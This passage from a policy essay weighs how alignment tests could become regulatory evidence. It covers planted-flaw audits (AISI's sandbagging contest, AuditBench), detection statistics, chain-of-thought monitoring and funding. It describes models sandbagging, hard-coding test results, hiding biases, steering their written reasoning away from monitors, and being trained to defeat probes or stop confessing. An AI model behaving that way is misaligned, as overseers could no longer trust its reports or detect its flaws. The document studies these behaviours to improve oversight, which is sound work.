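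In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task and checked whether performance on the whole task jumped. This exposed Cedar and cleared Maple, for a score of two out of five. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises, where it would have raised performance by about 35 percentage points.

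The training recovered the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, although it sometimes improved harmless models too. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without first having to detect it. This method won't measure a model's propensities, because training a model to behave well in a test changes the tendency the test is supposed to measure.

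Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew the answers. They found more features related to hedging, refusal and programming errors in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama model. One feature, labeled as acknowledging possibly incorrect information, was more active during the tests, but its activity correlated only weakly with how much the model was holding back. The researchers could not agree on whether any of this would have helped the blue team.

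AuditBench is a larger comparison, using 56 models that each have one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, rather than a person, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses about the flaw each time. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

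The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text.

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, with one notable exception. In one of the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation. With a sparse autoencoder it found the bias in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it found the bias in 15 runs with the tool that used varied openings.

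In another case, a model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder's features about the format of programming problems were a useful clue, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the flaw. Agents could check the right suspicion fairly easily, but they struggled to think of it, and a long list of features did not help much.

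The tools' usefulness also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their flaw from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points on average. In the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

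These results may understate how useful the tools are. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better investigator might learn more from the same clues. The study also predates the Jacobian lens, but a developer would have to test the lens in similar trials before claiming that it finds unknown flaws.

### What a clean audit is worth

Audits matter most to a regulator when they find nothing, because that is when the developer will ask for approval. Let π be the probability that a model has a serious flaw before the audit, d the chance that the audit detects a flaw that is there, and f the chance that it flags a sound model. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model is flawed becomes

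π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

This example uses an invented 20% probability that a model is flawed before the audit, and generously assumes that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of flaws, the best overall rate in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the probability to 9.5%. If it detects 22%, the average rate on AuditBench's hardest models, a clean result lowers it only to 16%. In the first phase of AISI's contest, the only model that got a clean result was a sandbagger, meaning a model that deliberately underperforms on tests.

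Better tools would improve these numbers, but proving the improvement would take many more planted flaws. The rule for clean runs also applies here. If a tool finds the flaw in all of n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 5% would therefore take about 60 independent flawed models and no misses. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 flaws and the main results all come from versions of a single Llama model, so they provide much less evidence than 56 independent cases would. AISI's researchers say that their ten models, including five from a practice round, cannot support any statistical guarantee.

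Planted flaws may also differ from accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one flaw may leave traces that make it easier to find than a flaw that developed diffusely. The flaws in AISI's models may instead be harder to find than accidental ones, because a team of experts built those models to defeat the investigators. Nobody knows which set of flaws is closer to those in a real frontier model, so d is still unknown for the models a regulator would have to judge.

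There is still a good case that interpretability could become the best evidence of alignment. A model's activations may show that it has recognized a test even when its behavior does not. The probes on Cedar detected something that people reading its answers missed. The Jacobian lens, published seven months after AISI's study, lets researchers read words instead of a single score, without deciding beforehand which words to look for.

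Skeptics can reply that none of this supports a claim that a flaw is absent. Gurnee and colleagues call their tool approximate and incomplete. It looks for concepts that correspond to single tokens, although they have extensions for longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. When they suppressed the patterns the tool reads, Claude lost its more complex reasoning but, as Anthropic explains, still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts. Most of what the model does therefore happens elsewhere, and a harmful habit that needs no deliberation might operate there too. A model might also mislead people without representing what it does as deception, and then a deception probe would have nothing to detect.

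The skeptics are right about the present tools, but the same experiment suggests how interpretability might support a limited claim that something is absent from a model. If complicated plans have to pass through the part of the model that the lens can read, finding no trace of such a plan there would be some evidence that the model has none. Researchers would have to show that this dependence holds across many models, including ones with an incentive to get around it. Until then, a regulator could reasonably treat a suspicious feature as a lead to check by testing the model's behavior, but should give little weight to a report that nobody found one.

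### Reading what the model writes

Developers already rely heavily on a simpler source of evidence, the model's written chain of thought. It is in ordinary language, so it can be read without a probe or autoencoder. When a model writes that it plans to get around a security rule, a monitor can stop it.

But the model writes this text and can leave things out. In one of OpenAI's tests, a hint changed Astra's answers to health questions, while its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared unrelated to the hint. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

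When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in how much the model's chain of thought revealed compared with earlier models. Astra writes less before it answers, and sometimes it writes almost nothing. Most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared when OpenAI compared passages of similar length, but on some tests Astra was still harder to monitor even when it wrote at length.

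Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave its models problems along with instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly.

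OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. If a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, the reasoning was visible. OpenAI infers that the risk may largely be confined to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. But AISI's results suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold, which would widen that category.

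The evidence is less alarming in other respects. Much of it comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In one such sabotage test, Astra almost never evaded a specialized monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning. Monitors with access only to actions worked better on Astra than on Sol. These action-only monitors are less useful for detecting sandbagging, because a deliberate failure can look just like a genuine one.

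OpenAI is still investigating the cause but is fairly sure it isn't the model's new design, which reportedly passes text through the same layers more than once. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a different worry among safety experts, that rivals will copy the technique and take it further until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

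OpenAI names monitoring of activations as one possible replacement. Activations should be more durable evidence, since a model that doesn't write down its reasoning still has to do the computation. But training can also make activations unreliable. Earlier research cited by Taylor and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to disguise its activations from a detector. AISI's contest barred the red team from doing this, but the team could still train in habits that it expected to confuse the probes, such as Baobab's double negatives, and these caused false alarms. A model trained directly against a probe might defeat it more thoroughly. A regulator who relied on a probe would need to know that the developer had not used it in training.

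## How would a research method become accepted evidence?

A regulator can use an imperfect test if it knows how often the test is wrong and has decided in advance what to do with each result. Nobody yet has reliable error rates for the probes, staged scenarios and automated audits that developers now offer as evidence of alignment.

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a detector for coding models that misreport their work, for example by claiming to have run checks that they skipped. Turning the paper into a regulatory test would take seven steps:

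1. The regulator and the researchers agree on a context of use. The detector might, for instance, pick out the coding models that need a deeper investigation before release.
2. The researchers write a fixed protocol, covering the prompts, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the score that counts as an alarm. After this they change nothing.
3. A separate team prepares planted-fault models and mixes them with sound ones. The researchers classify them all without knowing which are which.
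4. Several laboratories repeat the exercise on models from several developers.
5. The laboratories publish how often the detector misses a flawed model and how often it flags a sound one, with the uncertainty in both figures.
6. The regulator accepts the detector for the agreed context of use, or explains what evidence is missing.
7. The acceptance expires on a set date unless someone repeats the validation on newer models.

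The FDA's qualification procedure has rough equivalents of most of these steps. An expiry date matters less for a kidney test, because kidneys don't change much from year to year.

The context of use determines which errors a regulator can tolerate. The regulator can accept many false alarms from a detector that only selects models for investigation, since the investigation should show which models are sound. If the regulator wants to skip the investigation whenever the detector finds no flaw, the detector must almost never miss one.

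### What governments have begun

Most of the joint work between governments takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it took its present name and the UK became its coordinator. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

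The network has run three joint testing exercises, and the first showed why a protocol has to be so detailed. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. If the pass mark had been 90%, the model would have failed only in Singapore. The teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

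Scores on a reading test varied more, from 73.3% in the UK to 82.7% in the US, and this time the cause wasn't a bug. The US team had let the model reason step by step and spent longer improving its prompts. Either team's approach is legitimate, so a protocol has to specify which one to use.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second exercise, published in February 2025, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, came closest to a test of alignment. Its participants, who did not include the US, gave AI agents about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and some of the tasks invited fraud or the leaking of private data. Two other AI models graded the results, and people checked the grades. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models'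 grades differed from the human grades in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the models were too lenient. A detector that relied on graders like these could not have low error rates.

The scoring rule also made results hard to interpret. In one group of harmless but ambiguous tasks, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed if it did something risky, refused the task or could not work the tools. A low pass rate could therefore mean that the agent was careless, overcautious or incompetent. The participants concluded that human graders should record more than a pass or a fail.

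In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, number each version of a test, and write down their plans before they see the model. They should also adjust their settings on one part of the test items and report results only from another. This is good advice for the first two steps of the sequence, but the guidance doesn't cover propensity evaluations or the interpretation of results, and an alignment test needs both.

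Work on context of use shows signs of progress. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute advises evaluators to settle which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which NAAIMES cites, requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to remain valid outside test conditions. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office ran some of the cybersecurity tests in the third joint testing exercise, which gave staff of a body that supervises developers practice in running tests alongside other countries.

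The US standards agency NIST is pursuing two competing aims. It has drafted common practices for benchmarks, and notes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. It has also proposed a framework to help each organization design its own assessment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. A custom assessment may suit a company choosing a product, but a regulator needs many laboratories to run the same test, because otherwise nobody accumulates enough cases to know the test's error rates.

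The joint exercises have shown how hard it is to get laboratories to run a test the same way. They were not designed to check whether a test finds hidden flaws, which requires models with deliberately planted flaws. Individual research teams have begun that work, but no government or standards body appears to have accepted an alignment test for use in a stated decision or set an expiry date for one.

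### A hypothetical detector

All the figures in this example are invented. A detector catches 90% of flawed models and clears 95% of sound ones, and 5% of the models that developers submit are flawed. Out of 10,000 submissions, 500 are flawed and 9,500 are sound. The detector then produces these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Sound models | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
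| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

About 51% of alarms (475 of 925) are false, so an alarm from this detector would justify an investigation but not a refusal. A clean result is more useful because it lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 0.55% (50 of 9,075 cleared models).

That assumes the 90% is correct. Suppose it comes from a trial in which the detector caught 18 of 20 planted flaws. A worse detector could have done as well by luck. If its true detection rate is d, the chance of catching at least 18 of 20 is

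190d¹⁸(1 − d)² + 20d¹⁹(1 − d) + d²⁰.

This equals 2.5% when d is about 0.68, which is the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. At that rate the detector would miss 160 of the 500 flawed models, about three times the 50 the regulator expected. It would clear 9,025 + 160 = 9,185 models, of which about 1.7% would be flawed.

More planted cases narrow the range. If the detector kept catching 90% of them, the figures would be:

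| Planted flaws | Caught | Lower end of the 95% interval | Share of cleared models flawed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% | 0.8% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% | 0.7% |

The first 80 extra cases lower the pessimistic figure by 0.7 percentage points, and the next 400 lower it by only another 0.3. A funder would therefore do well to pay for about a hundred flaws, which must all be different rather than copies of a few, and then spend the rest of its money on making the flaws more realistic.

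The trial also needs plenty of sound models. If the detector cleared 19 of 20 sound models, its true clearance rate could be as low as 75%. At that rate, it would flag about 2,400 of the 9,500 sound models, and about 84% of its alarms would be false. Researchers may be tempted to neglect the sound models because building models with planted faults is more interesting.

The regulator also has to guess how many submitted models are flawed. If the true share were 20% instead of 5%, about 2.6% of the models cleared by the same detector would be flawed. With published error rates, a regulator can redo this calculation whenever its estimate changes, which it couldn't do with only a verdict of "passed".

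### Do planted flaws resemble accidental ones?

The main objection to this approach is that planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. If the detector caught 90% of planted flaws but only half of accidental ones, about 2.7% of the models it cleared would be flawed. That is worse than any result in the table above, and testing on more planted flaws would not reveal the problem.

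In AuditBench, how often an automated investigator found a flaw depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed it. Sheshadri and colleagues report an average success rate of 51.3% on models that had learned their flaw from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. If success rates can differ this much between two ways of planting and concealing the same flaws, they could differ just as much between planted and accidental flaws.

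Planting a flaw in a model can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them, with criteria its researchers had registered in advance. To qualify, a model had to show its documented flaw in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven qualified. A detector that finds nothing wrong with one of the other six may be right, and counting that as a miss would make its error rate look too high.

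Dropping the weak cases, though, would leave only models with conspicuous flaws, ones that appear in more than half of the triggering situations. A regulator may care more about a model that misbehaves once in ten thousand tasks, and a strict entry test would exclude such a model. It would be better to keep some models with rare flaws, confirm those flaws with many more runs, and report the detector's results on them separately.

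One way to test whether detection rates carry over to accidental flaws is to plant flaws less directly. Researchers could train a model on programming tasks whose automatic checks it can fool, and let it learn to cheat by itself instead of showing it examples. They would still know roughly what to expect, because they built the loophole, but the flaw would arise much as it does in a developer's own training. If detection falls steadily as the planting becomes more natural, the 90% figure is probably too optimistic for real models.

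Investigators could also study accidental flaws that developers have already found. If developers preserved models like the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, along with versions from before and after each repair, investigators could try to identify the flawed ones without being told which they were. The collection would contain only flaws that existing tests can find, so a detector's score on it would still somewhat overstate the detector's ability.

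A method biologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed might help with that bias. Suppose two detectors that work in unrelated ways examine the same large group of models. The first finds 10 real flaws, and the second finds 8, including 4 of the first one's 10. This suggests that the second detector finds about 40% of all flaws, so the total would be about 8 / 0.4 = 20. The two detectors found 14 between them, so about 6 remain hidden. The estimate is too low if both detectors tend to miss the same flaws, which is likely when a model is good at hiding them. It would still give a regulator a minimum figure for accidental flaws, which planted cases can't provide.

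### How tests wear out

A test that is accurate when a regulator accepts it can be useless two years later. One cause is that developers can train against it, even without meaning to cheat. Suppose the hypothetical detector flags a developer's flawed model, and the developer adjusts the training and tries again. If each new version is still flawed and has an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of seven versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Real versions resemble one another, so the chances would not be fully independent, but the developer is still selecting for models that the detector misses. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions a developer tested, as well as how the last one scored.

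Deliberate training can do more damage. To make the AuditBench models harder to investigate, Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, edited the confessions out of the answers, and trained the models on the edited answers. The stronger form of this training also penalized the original confessions. Afterwards the models confessed much less often, even in response to new questions, but they still had their flaws. A developer that trained a model until it passed an accepted test could likewise leave the flaws in place and make the test unable to detect them.

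Models also change for reasons unrelated to the test. For example, a test that depends on reading a model's written reasoning provides less information about GPT-6 Astra than about earlier models.

The simplest way to prevent training against a test is to keep its items secret. NIST launched a program in July 2026 that does this for general skills. Outside experts supply data on subjects such as genomics, and NIST tests models on it without letting anyone train on it, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Scale AI kept the data for its DualChem chemistry test out of circulation for a similar reason. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale has a commercial interest in demand for new tests, but overfitting is a well-known problem.

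Secrecy is harder to maintain for an alignment test. When evaluators run a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record every scenario. To prevent this, evaluators would need to run the model on computers they control or verify that the developer kept no records. Secrecy also makes it harder for other scientists to find mistakes in the test. Canada's institute proposes a compromise in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details. Extending that idea, a second institute could inspect the hidden items. Even with perfect secrecy, a model could recognize that an unfamiliar scenario is a test.

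Rotation means replacing some of the items at regular intervals, so that a leak stops mattering once the leaked items are replaced. The drawback is that a change in scores may come from the new items instead of the new model. Examination boards deal with this by carrying some old questions over to each new paper and using them to compare the two papers. Evaluators could do the same with scenarios, although the scenarios they carry over are the most likely to have leaked.

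Requalification means repeating the trial with planted flaws on newer models, and it is the only one of these remedies that would show whether the test still works after models have changed. It is also the most demanding, because somebody has to plant new flaws in each generation of models, and developers would have to let outsiders train copies of their latest ones. A full trial would probably take longer than the time between releases. A regulator could instead require a small trial for each release, and a full one when a developer changes the model's design, when a developer has used the test in training, or when an incident reveals a flaw that the test missed. Twenty planted cases are too few to measure a detection rate precisely, but they are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 40%.

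Keeping tests secret and rotating them slows the decline in their reliability, and requalifying them shows how far it has declined. A regulator that can afford only one of these three practices should choose requalification, because an outdated test that everyone still trusts may be worse than no test.

### Before any method qualifies

A regulator may have to make decisions for years before any alignment test completes this sequence. In the meantime, it could treat test results as advisory. Evaluators themselves recommend caution. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond a test's specific settings.

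Advisory results can still influence decisions. If a test shows that a model attacked a system it was told to leave alone, the regulator can read the transcripts, demand an explanation and order further tests, even if it doesn't know the test's error rates. A clean result deserves less weight while the test's miss rate is unknown. Officials and developers may get so used to an advisory test that it becomes a requirement in practice, even though no one has validated it. Publishing the test's known weaknesses with every result would make this less likely.

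The other option is to impose conservative margins, as American nuclear regulators did in 1974 when they knew too little about emergency cooling. In the hypothetical example, the regulator would assume that the detector catches 68% of flaws instead of 90%. It could also ignore clean runs in which the model mentioned being tested, and count ambiguous cases as misconduct. When two tests of the same model give conflicting results, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, it could act on the worse one.

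Safety margins are less reliable for AI test scores than they were for nuclear accident calculations. Nuclear engineers knew that assuming more decay heat would make the calculated accident worse, but AI evaluators often don't know which assumption is pessimistic, because a model's awareness that it is being tested can bias a result in either direction.

Limiting what the model may do provides a more reliable margin. The regulator could assume that the model has the flaw and limit the harm it could cause, for example by requiring a person to approve any action on a system that isn't on a permitted list. If the restrictions hold, they protect people even if every test is wrong. They also make the model less useful, and some sound models will have restrictions they don't need. The regulator should therefore announce in advance what evidence would persuade it to lift each restriction. That would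 give developers a reason to produce the evidence, as the NRC's 1988 rule did for reactor companies.

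## Should national safety institutes fund this research?

Planting flaws in models, running blind trials and repeating them for each new generation of models would be expensive. National safety institutes are natural candidates to pay because they already employ people who test frontier models, and some also fund outside researchers. The UK AISI's program is the best documented, but it was designed mainly to make models safer, and research on tests was only one part.

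### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The UK government's call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, offered grants typically ranging from £50,000 to £1 million and was open to universities, nonprofits and companies. Applicants had six weeks to submit an outline. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full application with help from an assigned sponsor.

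The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60, which it announced in February 2026 in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Many researchers evidently want to do this work, but it is less clear that AISI would have found many more good projects with a bigger fund, since it turned down about seven in eight applicants at the first stage.

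The money comes from governments, companies and philanthropy:

| | At or soon after launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public or publicly supported bodies | AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), UK Research and Innovation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Technology companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft |
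| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

The February expansion added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. This raises a question about independence, because the research may help regulators judge OpenAI's own models.

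In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described the £27 million as the total available and said that applications for another round would open in the summer. Its later *The Alignment Project* says that the first round alone awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. The later description is probably right. It works out at about £450,000 a project, well within the range of the grants, and a first round that used up the fund would help explain why AISI now thinks it "unlikely" that it will run a similar program in 2026. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. Some of the £27 million may be donated computing rather than cash.

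When the project began, its £15 million was worth about $20 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The article estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work the year before. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is much larger, at £59 million. Companies also pool some money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund gave just over $5 million to 11 projects, including one by Apollo Research on monitors for scheming.

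£27 million is about $36 million at Transformer's exchange rate. Between 1974 and 1985, the NRC spent an average of more than $60 million a year, before adjusting for inflation, on emergency cooling research, which covered one kind of accident. A comparison with what developers spend on their own alignment research would be more informative, but OpenAI's donation doesn't reveal its internal budget.

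### How much of the money pays for better tests

AISI asked for projects "to develop mitigations", meaning ways to reduce the risk from misaligned models. The two questions in its call were how people can stop an AI system from doing something dangerous when it tries to, and how they can design one that doesn't try. Neither covers how a regulator would know whether a solution had worked. But the detailed agenda was broader, and My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability and benchmark design alongside fields such as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science.

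The eight projects below show how varied the grants are:

| Project | What the researchers are studying | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Whether models recognize tests and behave differently in them | Propensity measurement, with some interpretability |
| Bei Jiang, University of Alberta | How to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing | Propensity measurement |
| Yonatan Kahn, University of Toronto | What models learn from simulated physics data whose true structure is known | Theory, possibly useful for interpretability |
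| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | How rules, incentives and memory shape an AI system's behavior | Theory |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | How to make the result of training more predictable | Theory and mitigation |
| Zhijing Jin, University of Toronto | Guarantees against misbehavior when several AI agents work together | Theory and mitigation |
| Linglong Kong, University of Alberta | Whether further training can reliably correct a model after release | Mitigation |
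| LawZero, a nonprofit | An AI system designed to be safe, with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them | Mitigation |

Only two of the eight projects are mainly about measuring propensities, and none is mainly about interpretability. AISI or the grantees chose to publicize these eight, so we can't infer the proportions among all 60 from them. But they show that a call aimed at mitigations also funded some of the research a regulator needs.

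The Tübingen grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*. They plan to release benchmarks for test awareness, methods for probing a model's internals, and recipes for training models with known faults. Ordinary sampling needs a huge number of clean runs to rule out rare failures, so for her project Jiang proposes to adapt statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events.

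AISI had good reason to emphasize mitigations, since reliably preventing harm would be more valuable than reliably measuring it. But a developer that adopted such a mitigation would have to show that it worked, and the regulator would still need a valid test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs smaller programs, described in its *Grants*. Its Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security and pays in monthly installments as researchers meet agreed milestones. AISI tells applicants that their work could inform its tests of real models. An earlier scheme supported 20 projects on how AI failures might disrupt systems such as health care or energy grids.

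A proper blind trial might fit within budgets of this size. In AISI's sandbagging contest, the investigating team spent 240 working hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, investigating 100 flawed models and 100 sound ones would take 9,600 hours, or five to six years of work for one person. The Tübingen grant pays for ten years of researchers' time. The full cost would be higher, because somebody would also have to build the models and pay for computing, and because AISI's investigators did badly in the time they had. Still, a fund that supported 60 projects could probably have afforded a modest trial if its organizers had made one a priority.

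### What other governments do

Canada pays for its part of the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research organization that works with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that CIFAR chose the four Canadian projects in the table above. Each gets C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, along with computing and expert help. The first year's grants total C$660,000. With these four projects, the research program CIFAR runs for the institute has 16.

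The American institute, CAISSI, has concentrated on testing products. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release and to do "targeted research". *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the institute had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had uncovered weaknesses that the companies then fixed. Those fixes benefit the public, but finding out how many weaknesses the same evaluations missed would take methods research.

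The EU's AI Office and Singapore's institute have worked on shared methods through the joint testing exercises. No American, EU or Asian public body backs the Alignment Project.

### The case for public money

Markets tend to supply too little of a public good, meaning one that everyone can use, whoever paid for it. A validated alignment test would be close to a public good. Watney (2023) applied this argument to AI in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He said that companies naturally spend less on understanding how models make decisions than on finding commercial uses for them, and that they publicize the benchmarks that make their own models look good. As an alternative, he pointed to NIST's test of face recognition systems, whose public ranking gives companies a reason to do well on a test they all accept.

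His testimony is three years old, and developers have since done a good deal of interpretability research, including Anthropic's work on AuditBench and the Jacobian lens. His point about benchmarks has held up better. OpenAI's scope test and AISI's cybersecurity scenarios still ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, and nobody had paid to find out which ranking was a better guide to real use.

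*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for federal funding after that summer's attack. Aaron Dorshow, a policy analyst at the group, says companies won't do enough because competition pushes them to put more capable models first and because the research is very hard. He wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act and fund long-term programs that build on AI Forge, a program at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. He also notes that federal medical research has increased the number of patents without displacing private investment.

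Dorshow's argument from competition is more convincing than the argument from difficulty. Difficult research is difficult for governments too, and developers have better access to models and computing. Difficulty is a reason for public funding only when the results are so distant or uncertain that a company would give up. Dorshow and Watney both cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent, but its researchers knew what they had to produce, and nobody can yet specify what a complete understanding of an AI model would look like. A collection of models with documented flaws is a more modest goal, and a funder could tell when it was finished.

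*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, describes in more detail how the US government could pay for interpretability research. Under its proposal, the White House would first name interpretability as a priority in its national plan for AI research. The budget office would then tell agencies to follow the plan, agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation would request money, and Congress would decide whether to provide it. The agencies could spend it on grants, prizes, or an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if somebody makes it.

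An advance market commitment, which pays only for results, could suit alignment tests well. An institute might, for example, promise £5 million to the first team whose detector finds at least 90 of 100 planted flaws and clears at least 95 of 100 sound models. But teams might design detectors that find planted flaws and miss the accidental ones that regulators care about, so the institute would have to keep making its planted flaws more realistic.

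The federation also wants federal agencies to prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes work. That would give developers a commercial reason to invest in interpretability, but agencies can't apply the preference until someone can rank models by how interpretable they are, which the federation concedes is difficult at present. If agencies adopted a poor ranking, developers would compete to score well on it.

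Doing some of the research themselves may also help institutes keep experts who can check companies' evidence. In nuclear regulation, Robert Colmar found faults in emergency cooling because he knew enough to rework a manufacturer's analysis. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they may not stay if they only read companies' reports. AISI can challenge a developer's evidence, but it can't make the developer respond because it can't refuse a license. In-house experts would be more useful to a body that could, or to one that advised such a body.

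### Should developers pay instead?

The case for making developers pay for the evidence is strong, because they create the risk and expect to profit from the technology. Drug companies pay for their own trials, and the FDA refuses a drug if the results are not good enough. The same rule for AI would spare taxpayers from subsidizing companies as rich as OpenAI. It would also give developers a stronger incentive than any grant could, because a company that couldn't sell a model without convincing evidence would put its best people to work on producing it.

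This is persuasive for product tests. But a burden of proof only determines who loses when the evidence is inadequate, and someone still has to decide what counts as adequate. OpenAI applied its own standards when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2. Drug companies have carried the burden of proof for decades, yet companies acting alone submitted few of the questionnaires in the FDA's qualification program. They had little reason to improve a measure for everybody, though they had every reason to prove that their own drugs worked.

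A user fee would let developers pay while a public body chose the research. The fee need not be large. If five developers had split the £27 million equally, each would have paid £5.4 million, slightly less than OpenAI gave voluntarily. A fee would also be steadier than donations. The FDA's university centers lost programs when their initial funding ended after three years, and AISI's grantees could face the same problem now that a second round of funding is in doubt.

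### Should a separate agency choose the projects?

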